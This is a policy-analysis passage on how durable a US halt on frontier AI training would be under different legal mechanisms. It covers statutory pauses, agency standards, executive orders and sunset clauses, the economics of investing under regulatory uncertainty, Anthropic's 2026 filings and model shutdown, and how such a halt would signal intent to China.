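| Method | What it takes | Usual time | What it can undo |
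|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Both chambers, normally with 60 senators to end debate, and the president's signature | Months, if the votes exist | Any halt |
| Expiry | Nothing | The date in the statute | A pause with an end date |
| Spending clause | A sentence in an annual spending law | Up to a year | Enforcement, while Congress keeps the clause |
| New agency rule | A draft, public comments and a final rule | One to three years, plus lawsuits | A standard that the agency wrote |
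| Congressional Review Act | Simple majorities and the president's signature | Weeks or months, for recent rules only | A standard that the agency wrote |
| Presidential order | A signature | A day for an earlier order, much longer if an agency has to change a rule | Whatever the president or the agency controls |
| Non-enforcement | An instruction to officials | A day | Penalties, for the time being |
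| Court ruling | A lawsuit | Months for a temporary block, years for a final answer | Any halt with a legal flaw |

The Senate's 60-vote requirement protects existing laws. Once Congress has enacted a pause, 41 senators can usually keep it by refusing to end debate on a repeal. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 removes that protection from new agency rules. For roughly 60 working days, the Senate can reject a new rule by a simple majority. The president has to sign the rejection, so the act matters mainly when a new president inherits rules from the other party's last months in office. After a rejection, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. Congress rejected an OSHA rule on repetitive-strain injuries this way in 2001, and OSHA has never issued another general rule on the subject.

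Congress can use a spending clause to prolong a halt or to suspend its enforcement. If it barred a licensing office from spending money on applications, the halt would continue, as it has for embryo editing. If it barred prosecutors from spending money to enforce a ban on training, developers could train, though the ban would still be law. Since 2014 Congress has stopped the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws, but a federal appeals court warned sellers in 2016 that prosecutors could charge them if Congress dropped the clause.

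An explicit statute has little force if the president won't enforce it. In 2024 Congress voted by large majorities to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending that instruction while the owner arranged a sale. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no penalties.

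AI developers would have the same worry about a pause. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so a training run that one president tolerates could lead to a trial under the next. Facing a possible 20-year sentence, as in the Sanders-Casar bill, many executives would probably wait for a repeal. A licensing law gives a friendly president a safer option, because the president's appointees can give a developer legal permission to train by approving its application.

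### Who controls a licensing commission

Congress used to be able to protect some agencies from the president by setting up commissions whose members could be fired only for misconduct or neglect. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress cannot give members of the Federal Trade Commission this protection, and it overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The majority's reasoning covers bodies that write binding rules, decide cases or sue companies, and an AI licensing commission would probably do all three.

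The same day, the Court left the protection for Federal Reserve governors in place because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI commission would have no comparable history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the Fed decision as a narrow ruling, in which the administration lost because it had not let the official argue her case.

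The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of commission members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. Under affirmative safety, both rules would tend to prolong a halt, because nobody may train until the commission grants a licence. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to grant one, and two members always refuse. The president can fire both, but the remaining three cannot grant a licence until the Senate confirms at least one replacement. A president who wants to keep the halt can leave the seats empty.

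### Eleven years of the coal plant limit

The best American example of a disputed standard passing from one administration to the next is the limit on carbon dioxide from new coal plants that EPA published on October 23, 2015. EPA assumed that each new plant would capture part of its carbon dioxide and store it underground. The Clean Air Act requires such limits to be based on technology that is "adequately demonstrated", and EPA maintained that partial capture qualified.

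Critics called the limit a ban. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote in *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA* that the limit prohibits new coal plants "as a practical matter" because the equipment is "simply not ready for commercial use". The Chamber sued in December 2015 with 15 other business groups. North Dakota had already sued on the day the limit was published. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline, the court paused the litigation in April 2017, soon after Trump first took office, and suspended it indefinitely that August. The court has never ruled on whether the limit is lawful.

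Trump's first administration tried to repeal the carbon capture requirement but ran out of time. EPA proposed a weaker limit in December 2018 but never finalized it. A week before Trump left office, EPA adopted a different rule, which allowed it to regulate an industry's greenhouse gas emissions only if the industry produced more than 3% of the country's total. Power plants produce roughly a quarter, so the coal limit stayed. President Biden's officials asked the court to throw out the 3% rule because of procedural defects, and the court did so in April 2021, less than three months after EPA adopted it.

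In 2024 Biden's EPA added much stricter rules for existing coal plants and new gas plants, but left the 2015 limit for newly built coal plants unchanged. EPA's *Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Electric Generating Units* (2025) proposed to abolish all of these limits, after Trump ordered agencies to look for rules that burdened energy production. The agency meant to finish by December 2025, but didn't sign a final rule until September 14, 2026, a year and a half after announcing that it would reconsider. That rule repealed most of the 2024 requirements.

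The limit for new coal plants has again stayed in force. EPA (2026) lists partial carbon capture for new plants among the standards it has only proposed to repeal. According to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*, the hearing on that proposal took place on October 1 and 2. By then the limit was nearly 11 years old and had remained in place through three changes of president.

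The coal limit's survival is weaker evidence of the strength of agency standards than it seems. Hardly anyone in the United States wanted to build a coal plant, so removing the limit was never urgent. EPA estimates that repealing all the remaining standards would save $370 million over 20 years, while the rules it had just repealed would have cost up to $310 billion, more than 800 times as much. EPA published the coal limit on the same day as the Clean Power Plan, the rule for existing plants at issue in *West Virginia v. EPA*. A great deal of money was at stake in that plan, and the Supreme Court suspended it in less than four months. It never took effect. An AI halt would be much more like the Clean Power Plan, because developers want to train their next models now.

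EPA's latest proposal could also make the reversal permanent. The final rule of September rests mainly on doubts about technology, which a later administration could answer with better evidence. In the new proposal, EPA argues that Congress never authorized these limits. E&E News' *Power plant repeal*, citing people briefed on the plan, describes this second step as a more lasting blow to future administrations' powers. If the courts agree with EPA, a future president who wanted the coal limit back would need a new statute. An agency could repeal a halting standard for AI in the same way, without a vote in Congress.

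### The AI order that lasted 15 months

A presidential order is even easier to undo. In October 2023, Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government and share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, without having to collect comments or explain what was wrong with the evidence. The Commerce Department had proposed a reporting regulation in September 2024 but had not finished it. If it had, the new administration would have needed another rule or a vote under the Congressional Review Act to remove it.

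The order only required reports and did not make any developer stop training. A halt by presidential order would be just as easy to revoke, and developers would have a far stronger reason to ask for its revocation. They could also plan around the next inauguration as its likely end date. The coal limit lasted longer partly because undoing it required a full rulemaking, which Trump's first administration never completed.

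### Statistics on the survival of laws

To measure how long federal policies last, the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 domestic programmes that the federal government created between 1971 and 2003. They recorded whether each one ended, changed form or lost funding, and compared the Congress that created it with later ones. University of Chicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that cuts, alterations and terminations were remarkably common, and more so after control of Congress passed from one party to the other. Terminations spiked in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency.

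Programmes are most vulnerable in their early years. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik says a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing or ending in each year of its first decade. At that rate, 60% to 66% of programmes would last ten years unchanged.

The politics of the original vote also matter. Congress later changes some significant laws and leaves others alone, and Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, attribute part of the difference to whether the parties shared control of the government when the law passed and how far apart the House and Senate were ideologically. So a pause that passed narrowly after hard bargaining may have different prospects from one that both chambers wanted, even if the texts are identical.

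I would be cautious about applying these numbers to AI. Most programmes give money or services to people who will defend them, while a pause mainly imposes costs on companies that will attack it. Even programmes that provide benefits can be cut. Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress and the courts have repealed or cut back several of the most important parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, some before they took effect. A policy can also remain law but have little effect. Haselswerdt (2014), in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, notes that a programme may be "underfunded or defunded" after enactment as well as repealed.

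These studies also cover only policies that won a majority and became law, so their survival statistics leave out pauses that never pass. The imagined senator had a 10% chance of passing an open pause and a 40% chance of passing a disguised one. The open pause might last longer once enacted, but it would have to last four times as long to produce the same expected number of years without training.

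### Would a standard outlast a pause?

Supporters of a safety standard can argue that it would last longer than a pause because an agency can change the tests without going back to Congress. When developers find a way around a pause's computing threshold, Congress has to amend the law, as New York's legislature did with its fracking ban, and each amendment gives opponents a chance to weaken the whole law. A standard may also provoke less opposition, since companies that expect to pass have little reason to fight it, and some may welcome a rule that keeps out weaker competitors.

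The second part of this argument no longer holds once developers realise that none of them will meet the standard, which may not take long. The Chamber sued over the coal limit after only eight weeks.

A more basic problem with adaptability is that officials who can tighten a standard can usually loosen it too, and they may not need to change the rule to do so. EPA spent 18 months on a partial repeal, but a new AI secretary could read an application, decide that the evidence was good enough and let the developer start training the same week. Someone might sue, but the model could be finished before a court ruled. The Delaney clause and California's nuclear law have lasted for decades, perhaps because officials cannot adjust them.

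The clause explicitly requiring refusal even if nobody meets the standard would protect a halt in court and also give it much of the durability of a pause. An official would then have to misapply the law to approve an unqualified model, which is harder than reinterpreting the word "safe". A standard that exists only in an agency's rules would probably last about as long as presidents supported it, unless the industry had little interest in doing what it prohibited. That exception would not apply to frontier AI, because its developers plainly want to continue.

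### End dates and renewal votes

Legislators who are unsure about a pause are more likely to vote for one that expires. They can support it without deciding what should happen in ten years, because they or their successors will get another say. Scheffler calls this an "enactment-entrenchment" tradeoff, in which supporters make a law easier to undo to get it passed.

Suppose an indefinite pause has a 10% chance of passing and, once enacted, a 10% chance of repeal each year. It would last ten years on average, so proposing it yields one expected year of pause. A two-year pause with a 70% chance of renewal each time would last about 6.7 years on average. Proposing it yields more expected years of pause than proposing the indefinite version if the end date raises the chance of passing above 15%. At a 25% chance, it yields about 1.7 expected years.

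The renewal rate is the weak point in this calculation, because an end date means that the pause's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to pass new legislation. Forty-one senators or a presidential veto can block the repeal of an indefinite pause, but they can also block the renewal of one that is about to expire.

The federal ban on assault weapons shows how a law with an end date can lapse. The House passed it in 1994 by 216 votes to 214, with a ten-year limit. In March 2004, 52 senators voted to renew it, but they had attached the renewal to a bill that then failed, and the ban expired that September. By contrast, Congress adopted a three-year moratorium on taxing internet access in 1998, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Internet companies and their customers wanted that moratorium to continue, whereas the best-organised groups in a fight over renewing an AI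 pause would mostly want it to end.

Expiry is also less reliable for agencies than for prohibitions. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* reports that programmes often keep receiving money after their authorization has lapsed. If Congress put an end date on a licensing department's budget authority but not on the ban on unlicensed training, the department might carry on as before. If its money ran out, developers would be worse off, because the ban would remain and nobody could approve them. For the halt to end on schedule, the end date has to apply to the prohibition itself.

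Congress could guarantee a vote on renewal a few months before the pause expires, with limited debate and a simple majority, much as the Congressional Review Act does for rejecting agency rules. A minority could then no longer end the pause by preventing a vote. Supporters would still have to persuade 51 senators that the danger remained, and a president could still veto the renewal.

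## What uncertain rules do to investment and research

An end date also affects what companies do while a halt is still in force. A developer has to order chips, sign leases and hire people long before it trains a model. If it doesn't know whether officials will let it train, it may do better to wait before spending anything. Economists worked out in the 1980s when this kind of waiting makes sense.

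### The value of waiting

Some investments are hard to undo. A company that builds a data center may get little for it in a sale if the government has just prohibited the work it was built for. Bernanke (1980) concluded in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a company should make such an investment only when the cost of delaying it exceeds the value of what the company would learn by waiting.

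The usual rule, to invest whenever expected benefits exceed costs, ignores this because it treats the choice as now or never. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, used simulations to show that a company could do best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. *Investment under Uncertainty*, a textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, treats the right to invest later as an option that has value, which a company gives up when it commits its money.

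Suppose a training site costs $100 million and returns $240 million if an agency allows training there, but nothing if the agency blocks it. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company will learn the decision in a year. If it builds now, its expected profit is 0.5 × 240 − 100, or $20 million. If it waits, it spends the $100 million only if the agency allows training, so it has an even chance of making $140 million a year from now. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth 0.5 × 140 / 1.1, or about $64 million today. Building now would be profitable on average, but waiting is worth about three times as much.

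If Congress passes a one-year pause, after which training is certain to be legal, the project is worth $140 million / 1.1, or about $127 million.

| What the company faces | Value today |
|---|---|
| It builds now, with an even chance of a refusal | $20 million |
| It waits a year for the same decision | $64 million |
| A one-year pause, then certain permission | $127 million |
| A two-year pause that Congress has a 70% chance of renewing each time | $82 million |
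| A pause with no end date and a 10% chance of ending each year | $70 million |
| A pause with no end date and a 5% chance of ending each year | $47 million |

The increase from $64 million to $127 million overstates the benefit of an open pause, because nearly all of it comes from replacing an even chance of permission with a certainty, and only a little from knowing the date. A fairer comparison is that the company would prefer a pause of up to just over eight years, if it were certain to end, to a one-year wait for an even chance of permission. Investors can tolerate a long pause if they are sure it will end, but they can never be quite sure because Congress can renew any pause. That risk reduces the project's value to $82 million at the renewal odds in the table.

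### When the pause has no end date

A pause loses most of this advantage if it has no end date, as with the data center moratorium in S. 4214. If the pause has a 10% chance of ending each year, the project is worth $70 million, only slightly more than under the coin toss. If the yearly chance is below about 8%, the company would prefer the coin toss.

An unknown end date does not by itself hurt the company. A pause with a 10% chance of ending each year lasts ten years on average, but the project would be worth less, only $54 million, under a pause of exactly ten years. The open-ended pause might end next year, and early profits are worth more than late ones, so a company that could wait for free would prefer the open-ended pause.

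But waiting usually costs money. Suppose the company can't start without engineers and a site, and keeping them ready costs $8 million a year. Under the ten-year pause, it can let everyone go and rehire in the last year, which lowers the project's value to about $51 million. Under the open-ended pause, it has to pay every year because any year might be the last, and the value falls to about $26 million. So a known end date matters most to companies with expensive specialists and equipment that loses value quickly, which describes every frontier developer.

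### When the only way to find out is to apply

The theory assumes that a company learns something by waiting. A company that waits for a vote in Congress will learn the result, but it won't learn much about what a licensing office would accept until somebody applies.

If an application costs $30 million in tests and paperwork, the opportunity to build the training site is worth $34 million instead of $64 million. A company that lets a competitor apply first learns much about whether its own application would succeed, without spending the $30 million. Each developer therefore has a reason to apply second, unless the first licence brings a valuable head start. If the chance of approval is only 10%, the opportunity is worth less than $13 million before the cost of applying, so nobody applies. A halting standard would then stop training without the agency refusing any applications.

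A published standard can also encourage investment that a dated pause would not. Suppose $20 million of safety research has a 30% chance of producing the evidence the agency wants. With the same site and discount rate, the research is worth about $18 million more than it costs. The research would earn the developer nothing extra under a dated pause, because training becomes legal on the same day whether or not anyone has made it safer. This may be the best economic argument for affirmative safety.

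It depends on developers knowing what evidence would count. If the agency has a 50% chance of rejecting good evidence, the chance of success drops to 15%, and the same research loses about $1 million on average.

### Measuring uncertainty about which rules will come

A developer can be unsure whether a rule will pass and what it will require, how officials will apply it, or whether it will last. Economists have studied each of these uncertainties, usually separately.

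The best-known work is about uncertainty over future policy in general. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, counted articles in leading American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and policy together. They checked the count against human readings of 12,000 articles. Their index rises sharply around close presidential elections, the September 11 attacks and the 2011 fight over the federal debt ceiling.

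To see whether the uncertainty affected companies, they compared firms that depend heavily on government purchases with firms that don't. When the index rose, the more exposed firms had more volatile share prices and cut investment and employment. The effect remained after they accounted for uncertainty in the stock market as a whole, which suggests that policy uncertainty was a cause, not just general pessimism. Defence, health care and finance companies were especially sensitive to uncertainty about policy in their own sectors.

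These comparisons capture only companies' dependence on government spending, and a Cato Institute brief on the research warns that they provide little evidence of how large the effect is across the whole economy. As a rough guide, Baker and colleagues estimated that a rise in uncertainty as large as the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 foreshadows a drop in investment of about 6%.

Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, combined the same kind of index with the accounts of publicly traded American companies. When policy uncertainty doubled, companies' quarterly investment was lower by roughly 9% of its average level. As the theory predicts, the drop was significantly larger at companies whose investments were harder to reverse. It was also larger at companies that relied more on government spending.

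Causation could partly run the other way, since governments propose more new policies when the economy is weak and companies are already cutting back. Gulen and Ion tried to address this by removing the part of American uncertainty that moved with Canada's, reasoning that a shared recession would show up in both countries. That helps, but it can't remove the effect of a slump confined to the United States.

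AI developers' investments are probably closer to the irreversible end. But chips are easier to resell or rent out than a half-built steelworks, and a finished model keeps earning money even if the government later bans new ones.

### Measuring uncertainty about how a rule will be applied

The closest study to AI licensing is about medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern compared how long the FDA took to approve the first high-risk device of a new type with how long it took to approve later ones. The first device took 7.2 months, or 34%, longer. Stern roughly estimates that this delay costs upwards of 7% of what a company spends to bring such a device to market.

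Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approval was meaningfully faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, so much of the delay for pioneers seems to have come from the agency not yet having decided what to ask for. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, which is consistent with the delay being harder for them to afford.

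An AI agency can apply this lesson fairly easily by writing down what evidence would be enough before the first company applies. If it can't, it will presumably have to work out its requirements at the first applicant's expense. The comparison is limited because every device in it was eventually approved. Under a halting standard no applicant gets approved, so every applicant is a pioneer, with no precedent to speed up its review.

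### Measuring uncertainty about whether a rule will last

Many American states require electricity companies to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. A wind farm built because of this rule may need many years to pay for itself, so its developer has to consider whether the state will keep the rule. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, found that the renewable rules brought in less new investment in states that had earlier passed and then reversed laws to restructure their electricity markets than in states without such a history. Investors seem to have relied partly on that history when judging whether a state would keep its renewable rule.

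*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, a set of slides by Fabrizio (2011), reports that after the rules took effect, New York added an average of 222 megawatts of capacity a year and New Jersey added 3. Size, wind and local opposition must account for much of that difference, so comparing individual states doesn't measure how uncertainty affects investment.

The same problem affects Holburn's (2012) comparison of two early leaders in renewable energy, Texas and Ontario. Texas set a target in 1999 that led to a goal of 5,880 megawatts by 2015, and had far surpassed that goal by 2010. Ontario announced a target of 2,700 megawatts in 2003 and had built barely half of it by the 2010 deadline. Holburn names Ontario's higher regulatory risk as one of several causes, but a comparison of only two places can't show how large a part it played.

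This research suggests that halting AI by an agency standard that each president can rewrite would discourage investment even when training is allowed. Suppose one administration halts training, the next allows it and a third halts it again. The second administration's permission would attract less investment than the same permission in a country whose rules had never changed. An open pause that Congress repealed and then restored would discourage investment just as much, but repeal takes more votes, so this should happen less often.

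### Anthropic's spending commitments

Anthropic had the most reason of any AI developer to worry about uncertain rules, but its accounts show little sign that they made it cautious in 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from an amended securities filing of November 2 that the company had made about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of sales. The part owed to Google's cloud business had grown by nearly $7 billion since the previous week's version of the filing.

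The company agreed to this while telling investors that the government might interfere. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company lists the June export restrictions as a risk in its prospectus and warns that similar actions could happen again. It also warns of "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the president's February order that federal agencies stop using its models, and from the Pentagon's blacklisting.

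Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, the company also tells investors that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster.

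In these documents, companies list almost everything that could go wrong, partly so that shareholders can't later sue for having been misled. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks another shutdown is. The commitments are better evidence, because a company that expected a long halt would be unlikely to promise to pay for two decades of computing.

One explanation, from Bernanke's rule, is that delaying an investment can cost more than the information is worth. Suppose a year's delay in the training-site example lets a competitor take some of the customers. If that cuts the return from $240 million to less than $144 million, building now is better than waiting, even with a 50% chance of refusal. Anthropic appears to see its position this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its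 rivals unless its models speed up its own research, and that it won't slow down alone.

A halt that covered every American developer would change this calculation by making waiting more attractive, since no domestic competitor could get ahead in the meantime. Both an open pause and a uniform halting standard would have this advantage over an order like the one in June, which stopped a single company.

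Flexibility is also expensive. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million largely on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which it says costs significantly more than capacity it books for several years. It presumably signed the short-term contracts because it lacked capacity, not because it feared regulation. But a developer that wanted to be able to stop buying computing when Congress acts would need the same kind of contract.

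Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has fixed costs and customers who are free to leave. During a pause on training, it could still sell its existing models, but an order that withdrew those models would leave it with those costs and much less to sell.

### What changed after the June shutdown

Several people tried to measure the effects of the June export-control order, and the most careful study looked at customers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, who had used Fable 5 in the three days before it became unavailable. It compared them with 8,908 developers who used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, and never Fable 5. Hua counted how many of the code changes each group proposed became part of a project within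 a week.

That share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the shutdown, after adjusting for changes in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect may well be zero. Across all their work, the Fable users opened about 5 proposals a day both with and without the model.

The measure could easily miss a real loss. More than 90% of the proposals succeeded even before Fable 5, which left little room for improvement, and in a sample, the person who wrote the proposal had also accepted it 95% of the time. Three weeks is also a short time, and people with a good substitute will manage. If Commerce had withdrawn Opus 4.8 as well, the result might have been very different.

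A more suggestive result is that many users did not come back. Before the shutdown, they named Fable 5 in 82.3% of the proposals where they named a model, but in only 26.9% during the two weeks after it returned. Some decline was nearly inevitable, because Hua picked developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, when many were probably trying it out. The stricter safety classifier may also have put some of them off. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that people had stopped trusting a product the government could switch off.

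Price may matter more than either. Ramp, a spending-software company, found in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. Ramp blamed the cost, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic still rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), from the payments firm Slash, shows Anthropic's share of AI spending rising from 48% in June to 68% in July. A swing that large in one month reflects the volatility of Slash's data more than any effect of the shutdown.

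*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (FutureSearch, 2026) compares forecasts made before, during and after the order. The central estimates of when Anthropic would go public and what it would be worth barely moved, but the pessimistic estimates worsened. FutureSearch had given Anthropic a one-in-ten chance of being worth less than $750 billion three months after listing, and the order led it to lower that threshold to $627 billion. Its estimated chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%.

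About three-quarters of the lost $123 billion came back when Commerce lifted the order, and Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, four weeks before FutureSearch's central estimate. These are one forecaster's judgements, not market prices, but they fit the theory that a risk can matter to investors without changing the most likely result. FutureSearch expected some of the damage to last because everyone now knew the government could switch off the flagship product.

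### Researchers and long projects

There is much less evidence on researchers. Baker and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces employment as well as investment, but they did not count scientists separately. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists employees among those whose opinion of the company could suffer from government action. The one direct example is the June order, which cut off foreign staff at Anthropic as well as customers.

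Time spent on research is at least as hard to recover as money spent on a data center. Suppose a doctoral student is considering a five-year project on how frontier models hide their intentions. If Congress has paused training until January 1, 2029, the student can plan to study existing models until then and new ones afterwards. If new models need approval from an agency that has refused everyone so far, the student may sensibly pick another subject. Similarly, a laboratory can offer a researcher a two-year contract during a two-year pause, but it can't tell a candidate how long an agency will keep refusing.

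Employing foreign researchers carries an extra risk if officials use export controls again. A laboratory that feared losing half a team overnight could reserve its most sensitive projects for citizens and permanent residents. They might be no better at the work, and the laboratory would lose much of the field's talent.

A badly designed halt harms safety research most, because that research has to produce the evidence needed to end the halt. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models more capable than today's, and a halting standard bars anyone from training those models until someone shows that they are safe. If the standard were applied strictly, researchers would have to study a model before they could get permission to train it.

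The problem is less severe than it sounds, because current models are poorly understood and researchers could spend years studying them if they kept access. A ban on large training runs doesn't affect existing models, but a shutdown order takes them away from outside safety researchers as well as attackers. Either kind of halt could include an exception for supervised research, with clear limits on who may train what. Developers would try to describe ordinary product work as safety research, so the exception would need its own rules and inspectors.

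### When discouraging investment is the point

All of these studies measure how much less companies invest when they are unsure about the rules. An estimate such as a 9% drop is useful to a finance ministry but is almost no guide to a halt, which is meant to cut frontier training to zero whether or not companies find the rules predictable. Under a halt, predictability would matter mainly for the chips, buildings and staff that would make a restart possible, and for the research that would make it safe.

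Some people who want a halt would welcome that fall in investment. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* concludes that stability matters if the government wants to stimulate investment. Someone who thinks frontier AI is moving too fast can therefore count an unpredictable standard as a success because it discourages investment. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, has also suggested that the world might benefit from a coordinated slowdown, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

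A predictable pause could also lead to a rush of training when it ends. Developers that know training will be legal again on January 1, 2029, can spend 2028 buying chips and preparing designs, then start their largest runs ever that day. The result might be two quiet years followed by an unusually dangerous one. Congress could reduce the rush by raising the computing limit in steps instead of removing it all at once.

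But vague rules are a crude way to discourage investment. They deter small companies before large ones and careful companies before reckless ones, because a company that ignores its lawyers won't be deterred by legal uncertainty. They also don't distinguish a new cluster for training frontier models from one for medical research. If Congress wants less investment in frontier training, it can tax or cap large training runs, and companies would know exactly what they were no longer supposed to build.

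## Pauses as signals to other countries

Like investors, officials in Beijing would have to guess how an American halt would turn out. They would want to know whether American companies had really stopped, for how long, and whether they would stay stopped if China's companies stopped too. They could not learn this from a White House speech, because a president who secretly planned to let development continue would give the same speech.

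### What makes a signal credible

A signal is informative only if an insincere government is less likely to send it than a sincere one. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the United States sincerely wants both countries to halt. They think a sincere government would pass an open pause with 80% probability and an insincere one with 10%. If Congress then passes the pause, they should raise their estimate from 30% to about 77%. They would learn less from a halting standard, because a government might want one for other reasons, such as gaining power over companies or avoiding blame. If a sincere government would still pass the standard with 80% probability but an insincere one would pass it with 50%, its passage should raise their estimate only to about 41%.

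Costs usually deter insincere governments from sending a signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of cost. A leader can sink costs by taking an expensive action now, such as mobilizing troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also makes war more likely because a leader who has promised to fight finds it hard to back down.

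Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars now usually treat commitment and signalling as alternatives, but an open pause would do some of both. American companies would lose months of training, and a Congress that promised a halt until 2029 but lifted it in 2027 would have to explain why. Companies would lose just as much training under a halting standard, but it would commit no one to a halt, because an official could approve a model without breaking a promise.

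Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two types: installment costs, which a government commits to now and pays over time, and reducible costs, which it pays now but can partly recover by following through. In Quek's experiments, every type improved credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did when costs were low. Equipment for monitoring data centers might be a reducible cost, since a government that bought it would recover most of its value only if there was a deal to monitor.

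### Legislatures and voters

In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin argued that legislatures make a country's promises more believable. A president can sign an agreement that Congress later refuses to fund or carry out. If legislators take part from the start, other governments learn early what the legislature will accept, and the promise is more likely to be kept. On this view, a statute would be a much more believable signal to Beijing than an order like the Commerce Department's letter in June, which one official imposed and withdrew within 18 days. But it would be a weaker signal than it once was, because President Trump declined to enforce the law banning TikTok.

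Whether voters punish broken promises is harder to establish. The political scientist Michael Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), a survey experiment with just over 1,100 American adults. Participants read about a country invading its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, while in another the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

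Later work has weakened this result. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), found that leaders in real crises usually avoid clear threats, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that fear of voters had decided any of them. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) showed that part of the penalty in such experiments comes from people who dislike the threat itself, whether or not the president carries it out.

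Tomz tested a threat, but a pause is also a promise of restraint. Jack Levy and colleagues tested a closer case in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), where some respondents read about a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. Respondents disapproved of this too, but less than they did of an empty threat. A president who lifted a pause early would therefore probably lose some public approval for the inconsistency, though less than Tomz's figure suggests.

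A pause may be easier to sustain if voters care mainly about the policy itself. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. If a president restarted training, the decision would be unpopular even if nobody remembered the promise. But respondents were asked about speed, not about what they would give up for a pause, and they might answer differently after a year of headlines about Chinese models overtaking American ones.

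### What Beijing could observe

| What Beijing wants to know | Open pause | Domestic safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The threshold in the statute | The definition of a covered model, and however officials interpret "safe" |
| Duration | The end date, or the votes needed for repeal | Nothing definite, since an approval could come any week |
| Exceptions | Those in the text, though military projects may be secret | Waivers and individual approvals, some of them confidential |
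| Compliance | Little without inspection | Little without inspection |

An open pause is easier to interpret than an unmeetable standard in the first three rows of the table. A Chinese analyst could read the pause statute in an afternoon, but would have to follow the agency applying a standard for years to learn whether it ever approved anything. Even then, the analyst couldn't be sure whether the companies' models had fallen short or officials had decided to reject them regardless. Exporting countries had a similar problem with Europe's undeclared halt on genetically modified crops, because they had to prove it existed. Exceptions could ruin either signal. If Congress stopped private companies but exempted the Pentagon, Beijing might reasonably conclude that the United States was moving AI development into secret laboratories.

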